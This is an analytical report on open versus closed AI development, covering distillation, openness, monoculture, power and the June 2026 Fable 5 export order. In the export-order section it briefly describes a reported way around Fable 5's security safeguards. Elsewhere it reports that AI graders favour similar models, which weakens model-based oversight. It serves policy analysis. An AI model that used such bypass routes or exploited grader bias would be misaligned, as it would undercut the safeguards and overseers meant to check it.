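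In this game, the competitor distils most when the leader charges a moderate price. If the leader charges a high price, a cheap and mediocre model will sell well, so the competitor has less need to copy. A competitor that distils can offer a better model than one that gets its training data elsewhere, which benefits users. The leader can lose money overall, even though the competitor pays for the answers it copies. A large enough penalty stops distillation, but if it also keeps the competitor out of the market, the leader can go back to charging a monopoly price.

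Sen and colleagues treat the quality of the leader's model as fixed, so their result shows who gains from distilling an existing model, but not whether the leader would still pay to train the next one.

Closed developers regard unauthorised distillation as free-riding. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that a student model inherits much of its teacher model's capability "at a fraction of the cost". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published documents on the problem in 2026, which Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and the reasoning needed for long tasks, the areas where Moonshot later reported the best results for its Kimi K3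 model. This overlap suggests that distillation may have helped, but many developers were concentrating on the same skills, and no court has tested the accusations.

Others see distillation as ordinary learning. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a student model copies no files and asks what anyone has stolen. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, accepts that companies should stop rivals from hacking or tricking their services, but objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and businesses depend on.

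Part of this disagreement is about how followers get the answers. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive, whether or not learning from a competitor's product is acceptable. The economic disagreement is the one Arrow identified. A closed developer earns money by selling answers, but every answer reveals a little of what its model has learned. The more of that knowledge followers can recover, the smaller the leader's head start and the weaker its reason to invest. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

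Taboga gives two reasons why distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, may contribute less than people assume. Small errors accumulate in long tasks. If a student departs from what its teacher would have done in 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The teacher's examples also don't show how to recover from these errors, because the teacher didn't make them. Developers teach recovery through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for success.

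The other reason is that companies now hide or summarise their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful material for training a student model. Taboga concludes that the value of distillation is still an open question, since a student might match its teacher on benchmarks but not on long tasks.

### How open should a developer be?

A developer can choose how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu and colleagues, revised November 2026) examines how much a profit-seeking company would choose to publish and whether a government should require more.

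Their model has two developers and one deployer, a company that turns an AI model into a product for users. In the first period, only the incumbent developer offers a model. It sets a high or low licence fee and decides how open to be. Openness covers documentation, tools and legal permissions as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to spend adapting the model. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

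Xu and colleagues write the deployer's first-period cost as cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where Q₁ is the quality of its product, η₁ is the incumbent's openness and c sets the scale of costs. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer does more of it and pays more in fees. But published tools and information also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. The deployer's experience favours the incumbent, because some of what it has learned applies only to the incumbent's model, and k measures how valuable that experience is. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ is at least η₁, which means its experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the entrant.

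The incumbent has three sensible strategies:

- **Harvest.** It charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period. This is best when experience is worth little.
- **Defend.** It charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate.** It charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience, which lets the incumbent be more open and still keep its customer. This is best when experience is worth a lot.

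If a government requires full openness, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it charges the high fee while it can. A company that was already choosing Harvest changes nothing. Under Defend, the fee stays the same and openness rises, so welfare improves. Under Dominate, the deployer gets more openness but pays a higher fee and may put less effort into its product. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if this early loss is larger than the later gain from an entrant whose model is easier to adapt.

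The table applies their equations to values from their charts (revenue of 5 per unit of use, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is the companies' profits plus the users' surplus.

| | Defend (k = 0.21) | Dominate (k = 0.26) | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 0.36 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Product quality, first period | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
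| Product quality, second period | 7.6 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Incumbent's profit | 8.1 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Total welfare | 58 | 159 | 154 |

With these values, requiring openness more than doubles welfare when the incumbent would have chosen Defend, and reduces it by about 3% in the Dominate case. The trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis allows. It can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model. The trap is therefore possible, but it is a weak general argument against openness.

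A more serious limitation is that Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models constant and leave out investment in research. The incumbent's profit falls from 9.5 to 7.8 in the Dominate case, but in their analysis this can't make next year's model worse. They count the benefits of spreading a model more widely but not any effect on who will train the next one.

### What happened after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

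In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best model on mathematics and science. DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford University's AI Index puts the computing cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million. Many investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected, though analysts have since questioned DeepSeek's figures.

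Taboga compared share prices after the releases of R1 and K3. For each release, he chose a short window based on when market commentators had seen a reaction, then measured the change in closing price from the first day to the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
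| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

These are raw changes, and Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

After R1, the biggest stock market losses were among companies that supply computing, but after K3 they were among other Chinese AI developers, including Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Zhipu and MiniMax depend heavily on their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models but have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares moved much less. If Taboga's reading is correct, a new open model does the most damage to developers that have no other business to pay for training.

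The fall in chip demand that investors feared after R1 didn't happen. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Weekly use of all models on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, although their share fell. OpenAI also released open-weight models.

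Taboga thinks lower prices increased AI use enough to more than offset the savings in computing. This counts against the view that a cheap open model makes investment collapse. It doesn't establish that R1 increased investment, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without R1. Nvidia's revenue also includes chips for running models, so it is a poor measure of spending on training.

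### Could open development pay for itself?

Sharing research also saves money. If five developers each spend 1,000 to reach the same capability in secret, society pays 5,000 for something that one of them could have trained and shared for 1,000. Anysphere avoided some of this duplication when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5.

Bostrom weighed these savings against weaker returns and found no general answer. He argued that slightly slower progress could be worth accepting because people would get each advance sooner and more cheaply, but that a large slowdown would outweigh these benefits, especially over a long period. He also cited a theoretical model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovations sometimes drive out so much commercial research that growth falls.

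There has been no sign of a large slowdown since R1, but closed developers earned most of the revenue throughout that period. This is evidence that open and closed development can grow together, but we can infer little from it about how open development would do alone.

Without closed leaders, open developers would lose the best models to distil from. If they only distilled, progress would stop, since in Sen and colleagues' model no student can overtake its teacher. But they also do original research. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1's reasoning with reinforcement learning, a stage that reportedly cost about $294,000 in computing. Any developer can also study and build on another's published weights. Open development would therefore probably continue, at a pace that depended on funding.

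Moonshot's $300 million of annual revenue would cover the estimated computing cost of one training run like Llama 3.1's, with $130 million left for salaries, experiments and serving its customers. That margin is narrow for a company trying to reach the frontier, and price competition from hosts would reduce it further. Alibaba and Nvidia can fund training from their other businesses, and governments can fund it from taxes. If they became the main funders, many people could still run and modify the models, but a few large companies and states would decide which ones to train and whether to publish them.

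## Whether many developers produce diverse models

Even if only a few large companies and states pay to train models from scratch, people who download those models can change them. Continuing to train an open-weight model on new examples costs far less than starting from nothing. Supporters of open development therefore expect that many developers, with different customers and opinions, will produce models that behave differently and fail in different places. There is much better evidence for the differences in behaviour than for the differences in where models fail.

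### The case for variety

A company that sells one model to the whole world has the most reason to improve it for the customers who spend the most, so speakers of a small language may wait years for a model that works well in their language. With open weights, a local university can train an existing model further on texts in that language. South Korea has gone further by paying Korean companies to train their own models.

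The same argument applies to models built for specialised work, such as Anysphere's coding model. A law firm or seed company whose market is too small to interest a frontier developer could adapt an open model to its own documents.

The argument from flourishing is that open weights let people choose the rules their models follow. A closed developer decides what its model will refuse to discuss and how it handles religion, sex and politics, and can change those decisions overnight. A crime novelist and a religious school would want different rules. If they have the weights, each can retrain the model to follow their own rules and keep that version for as long as they like. Most people will never retrain a model, but one organisation can publish an adapted version for thousands of others to use.

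### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom pointed out that sharing also works against variety. Developers who have to invent everything themselves will probably arrive at different designs, but many will copy one another's code and algorithms if they can. Their systems may then be slight modifications of one template, all with the same flaw. He meant flaws that make an AI system escape its designers' control, but the reasoning applies equally to ordinary mistakes.

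Openness increases the number of developers but also makes their work more alike, so Bostrom called its net effect on diversity "ambiguous". He didn't conclude that closed development produces more variety. A single company's models may be even more alike than those of many open developers.

Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 150,000 modified versions, but they all descend from Alibaba's models, and a flaw in the original can pass to every version whose maker didn't find and correct it. The count also doesn't show how much the versions differ, since a copy that someone has only compressed to fit on a laptop may count as much as one trained on a new language.

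### Five models and one flaw

Suppose a hospital has five models examine each scan, and a doctor looks again if any of them reports a tumour. Each model misses a tumour with probability 0.1. The hospital misses a tumour only if all five models miss it.

If the models fail independently, the chance that all five miss is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If they are identical, it is 0.1, and the hospital gains nothing from the other four. If there is an even chance that the models share a flaw and fail together, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all five miss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.00001, or about 0.05.

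| | Independent | Even chance of a shared flaw | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least three fail | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The first row is the same in every column, so testing each model separately wouldn't reveal the danger. Adding more models also does little to reduce it. A sixth would cut the chance of a miss tenfold if the models were independent, but would leave the 0.05 almost unchanged. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw raises the chance of a miss to 0.001, a hundred times the figure for independent models.

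### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Researchers call wide reliance on the same or similar models a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a monoculture can make everyone's decisions worse even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

An example with invented figures shows how. Two firms each have one vacancy, and there is one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiters identify her 60% of the time, and the two teams make mistakes independently. An algorithm identifies her 80% of the time, but if both firms use it, they receive the same ranking. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and a firm that overlooks her hires someone ordinary.

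| Chance that a firm hires her | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each hires her 40% of the time. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have hired her 42% of the time. One firm's recruiters often noticed her when the other's overlooked her, but an error in the shared algorithm makes both firms miss her.

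The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. At 90% accuracy, each firm would hire her 45% of the time. Whether monoculture does harm therefore depends on both how much accuracy people gain by all using the best model and how much independence they lose.

### Do current models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike models are using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

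| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (open models) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that people choose too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions.

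Some pairs of models agree more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a basic architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. On Helm, a version of Meta's Llama that can process images gave the same wrong answer as an earlier text-only Llama 97% of the time, probably because Meta built the newer model on the older one and most of the older model's mistakes carried over.

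This supports Bostrom's objection, but shared designs explain only part of the similarity. Pairs with different developers and architectures still gave the same answer to roughly 40% of the Hugging Face questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models. Closed developers do these things too, so keeping weights private wouldn't guarantee variety.

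More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. Their starting point is that good models agree often by chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. A measure of similarity should count only the agreement beyond this:

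similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. Goel and colleagues refined this formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

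They applied their measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted these into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and a preliminary check suggested that switching architecture might not be enough to restore variety.

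Comparing models from different developers reduces the effect of shared ancestry but doesn't remove it, since one developer can build on another's open model. The tests may also contribute to the trend, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, the most accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so they can't show how alike Kimi K3 and its rivals are.

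Similarity matters when people use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the official solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama's, although the Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Choosing a grader from another company doesn't prevent this bias if the two companies' models are similar.

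### What happens to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also tested the theory of monoculture on hiring. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that use these ratings.

In one simulation, 20 firms offer the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share was about 20%, much lower than with a single model but still much higher than with independent choices. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the job, in which case those rejections were correct.

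A second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. As Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts, firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the newest model from each of the five developers. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

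The applicants who found jobs did best under a single model. Those the model rated highly received several offers and could take the one they preferred. Monoculture can therefore benefit these applicants while leaving others with no alternative.

### Do models have the same ideas?

Models' wrong answers on exams reveal little about how imaginative they are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were, with 1 meaning practically identical.

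Average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the effect. Any two sensible responses to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They therefore looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The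 models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. When 43 open-weight models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 90% of the responses compared it to a river. A newer group of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 81% of responses. Dozens of separately released models can therefore produce the same idea most of the time. The two groups received slightly different requests, so the gap between them doesn't establish that open models are less imaginative.

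The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might repeat it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people and found that models' creative responses were much more alike than people's.

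Users can reduce the repetition by rewording their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewording cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Rewording also works with closed models, so users don't need open weights to reduce repetition.

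### When another model makes users worse off

Users can choose only among the models that platforms offer, so developing more models may not give them more choice. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market in which platforms choose models and users choose platforms. Its simplest example has two equally large groups of users and two platforms that can each offer one model. Users go to the platform whose model suits them better, and a platform earns more when it attracts more users and serves them better.

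| Quality for users | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.84 |

When only the first two models are available, one platform offers Model 1 and serves group A, while the other offers Model 2 and serves group B. Model 1 stays in use despite its poor average because it serves group A better than Model 2 does, which is the commercial argument for variety. Users receive an average quality of 0.85.

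Then a developer releases Model 3, which works well for both groups. The platform that offered Model 1 switches to it and keeps group A. The other platform earns 0.40 by serving group B with Model 2 (half the users at a quality of 0.80), but it could earn 0.42 by offering Model 3 and taking half of all users, so it switches too. Group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03. Average quality falls to 0.84, even though Model 3 is better on average than either of the old models, and both platforms now offer the same model.

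Open weights can solve this problem. Model 2 still exists, and if anyone can host it, a third platform can enter and offer it to group B. The new platform earns 0.40, more than the 0.28 it would earn as the third seller of Model 3. Average quality then rises to 0.855, the highest possible with these models. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter also offer many models, which makes it less likely that a useful one will disappear.

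A new platform doesn't always help. In another example from Wei and colleagues, a third platform makes the others switch models indefinitely, and average quality falls from 0.215 to 0.210.

They also tested their theory on five versions of an image generator with six groups of users. When three platforms chose among the versions, adding a new one increased diversity only if it was good at something new, such as drawing ships and trucks. Adding a strong version that specialised in cats and dogs, as an existing one already did, made the platforms more alike. Adding platforms increased both diversity and average quality, though quality never reached the best possible level.

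The number of models on Hugging Face is therefore a poor measure of variety. Another modified version of Qwen that does slightly better at popular tasks may reduce the variety that people use, while a single good model for a neglected language increases it.

### Choice without independence

Open release clearly gives people choice. They can adapt a model to their language or work, reject its developer's rules, and keep a version that the developer has abandoned. This supports the argument from flourishing, because someone who dislikes one model needs only one acceptable alternative. The crime novelist can benefit from switching models even if both choose the same wrong answers in a chemistry exam.

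Having many developers is not enough to make models fail independently, which matters to a hospital that uses five models. Hundreds of open models, many from unrelated developers, chose the same wrong answer about three times as often as chance would predict. None of these studies compares development with and without open release, so they don't show that openness made the models more alike.

Openness does make the problem easier to measure. Goel and colleagues could compare 130 models because Hugging Face publishes each model's answer to every question. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track how far models' errors overlap. The hospital could then choose the models least likely to miss the same tumour, which it can't do by picking five different brands.

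## Whether open models spread power and keep the peace

Supporters of open development often argue that wide access to capable AI prevents anyone from dominating everyone else. Some mean that it keeps companies and governments from dominating citizens, while others mean that it keeps one country from dominating the rest, and these two claims need different evidence.

### Citizens, companies and governments

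Elon Musk argued in 2015 that if everyone has AI, no individual or small group can use it to overpower the rest. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, defended a similar view in his July 2023 essay "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". Some politicians and AI companies wanted the state to license developers of powerful models. Howard predicted that licensing would leave a few companies and officials with the full models and everyone else with a restricted product. He considered that concentration of power dangerous in itself, and preferred rules on how people use AI.

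In 2024, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, published a related argument that governments should treat decentralising AI as a goal in its own right, "comparable to anti-trust efforts". The contributors concede that creating new models is "prohibitively expensive", so their proposal relies on cheap adaptation of existing models and on public money for computing.

The argument is that a company that raises its prices or bans a political campaign has less power over customers who can switch to an open model, even if few ever do. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu called open models "the only counterweight" to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. They complained that Anthropic had made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's. "Duopoly" overlooks Google, but the complaint is a fair example of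 a power that open weights remove.

The argument that open models spread power is weaker when applied to governments. A citizen with a capable model can get legal advice or check official claims, but the police still have the power of arrest. Open weights also remove a check on the state, because a government that can download an equally good model doesn't need a closed developer's consent. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

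### Countries and their suppliers

The international argument for open models has two parts. First, if a country has its own copy of a model, no foreign company or government can cut off its access. Second, rival countries with similar AI would deter each other from attacking, because none could expect an easy victory.

The United States provided a test of the first part in June 2026, when it suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

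### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models kept working.

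According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Reuters saw a copy, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. He required a licence for any export, including a transfer to a foreigner in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

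Anthropic believed instead that the government issued the order because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

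The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users, which Harvard Law Review found an odd choice. Export control experts told Reuters that customers use these models remotely, and that the export regulations don't cover remote access. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, one of which was whether other public models with the same capability, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

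By then the order was no longer in force. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the administration let a group of government-approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quoted the letter that removed the licence requirement.

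### What a copy of the weights would have changed

European officials took the order as a warning. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the suspension as the first real use of a "kill switch" against advanced AI models. It also cited two earlier cases involving ordinary software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

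The French AI and Digital Council also pointed out that keeping data and chips in France wouldn't prevent a cut-off, because an American company can still switch off its own service. A French organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have this problem. The June order worked because Fable 5 had never left Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have disabled downloaded copies on 12 June.

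This is good evidence for the narrow claim that nobody can cut a country off from a model it has already downloaded. The benefit in June would have been modest, though. The best open model at hacking, GLM-5.2, was months behind the best closed models, so it would have been a weaker substitute for anyone who needed Fable 5 to secure their software. They could also have used GPT-5.5 or an older Claude. Open weights would be much more valuable if the United States restricted all its closed developers at once, or for years, which it hasn't done.

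A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and European researchers disagreed about how to secure access to newer ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who doesn't believe Europe can build models to compete with Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European developers, because he thinks nobody should rely on companies to keep publishing weights.

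Röttger's contracts would help only if they bound the government as well as the supplier. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers, but the law required it to cut them off.

### Who owns the chips

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Holding them requires at least twelve Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, plus more for the text that users send. A ministry, a university or a medium-sized company can afford this.

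Even when everyone has the same weights, organisations with more chips can run more copies of the model. An organisation with 12 chips can run one copy of K3, while one with 12,000 can run a thousand, enough to read a thousand times as many documents or search a thousand times as much software for flaws. Where AI does work that people used to do, this is like having a thousand times as many staff.

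In spring 2025, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey of 500 large computing clusters. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the survey, up from about 40% in 2019. About 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries combined. These shares are rough, because the survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters and companies have built many more since. But the imbalance is large enough to limit what free model weights can do for a country such as France or Japan.

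Bostrom concluded from this inequality that openness protects existing powers against newcomers, which is very different from Musk's picture of power in everyone's hands. If developers keep their discoveries secret, a small, previously unimportant group that makes a breakthrough could gain enormous influence. If they share them, influence goes to whoever has the most hardware, mainly governments and companies that are already powerful. Whether protecting these powers is good depends on how far one trusts them.

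Scott Alexander's contrast between free yeomen and corporate serfs has the same difficulty. A yeoman owned the land he farmed, but someone who runs an open model on a rented server has a copy of the model without owning the hardware it runs on.

Having more chips doesn't necessarily help a country either. The French AI and Digital Council welcomed the new data centres in France but warned that they won't reduce dependence if American technology companies take most of the capacity.

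### When the owner of the chips is also a competitor

Some companies that run models for other businesses also sell products of their own. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) analyses how such a provider could use its position. A provider might give rival products slower or less reliable service than it gives its own. This wins it some of the rivals' customers, but it also loses fees when rivals stop buying. Besanson's result for the difference in service quality can be written as:

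quality gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − R/q] / γ

The first part is the gain from winning customers, which grows with α, the importance of the AI service to the finished product, and m, the provider's profit margin. S is the market share of the provider's own product, and s is a typical rival's share. The second part is the lost fees, where q is the quality that rivals receive and R is larger when rivals are more willing to leave. γ is the cost of providing quality.

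Suppose α is 0.5, m is 1, S is 0.4, s is 0.1 and γ is 0.2. The provider gives its own product a quality of 0.6. If R is 0.04, it gives rivals 0.4. If rivals become twice as ready to leave, so that R is 0.08, and market shares stay the same, it gives them 0.58, and the discrimination almost disappears.

Besanson studied closed models, but the result suggests how open weights can limit the power of chip owners. A business that uses DeepSeek's weights can switch hosts and keep the same model, which makes leaving easier and raises R, as long as several hosts have spare capacity.

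Competition between hosts doesn't help with another form of discrimination that Besanson describes, in which a developer reserves its best model for chosen partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations for security reasons. An excluded business can't get the stronger model from hosts of weaker ones.

### The program that runs the model

People who have the weights and the chips still need a program to run the model. A popular choice is llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could use Meta's Llama models without expensive Nvidia hardware. It reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 3.5 gigabytes and fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Ollama and LM Studio, two well-known applications for running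 models at home, depend on llama.cpp.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, and infers each contributor's employer from email addresses, profiles and membership lists. Individuals made about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, as the share from company employees and the core team grew. The code for Nvidia's chips received about 800 changes, compared with 420 for Apple's and 130 for Huawei's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face.

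Lee and colleagues conclude that local use spreads participation while control moves to chip makers, distributors and core maintainers. Their evidence is better for influence than for control. Employees of a chip maker can make sure its products work first and best, and Hugging Face can make its own site the default place to get models. But llama.cpp's code is public, so if Hugging Face abused its position, other programmers could copy the project and develop it independently, an option Anthropic's customers did not have in June. llama.cpp also ran on 17 types of hardware by March 2026, which makes its users less dependent on any one chip maker.

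Carrying on alone could still be expensive, because new model designs keep appearing and somebody has to adapt the program to each one. Lee and colleagues want governments to fund this work, which would matter more to a country seeking independence than another set of free weights.

### Capture and singletons

People in this debate often confuse two fears, though either could come true without the other. One is that a small group will capture AI and use it for its own benefit. The other is that the world will end up with what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top.

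| | A small group has control | Control is widely shared |
|---|---|---|
| One agency at the top of the world | A global dictatorship | An elected world government |
| Several independent powers | Rival dictatorships | Many democracies |

Bostrom's distinction matters because a singleton could prevent wars between states and enforce limits on dangerous technologies, both of which are hard for rivals to agree on. Someone who fears capture, but not central authority itself, might therefore accept a singleton that answers to everyone.

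Open weights make a singleton less likely because they help followers keep up with the leader, but they do less to prevent capture. Several governments could each use the same open model to watch their own populations, which would leave a balance of power between states but very little freedom inside them.

### What authoritarian states gain

China's army has used an American open model. In 2024 researchers from institutes under its Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for collecting and processing military intelligence that they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta could not enforce the ban on people who already had the weights.

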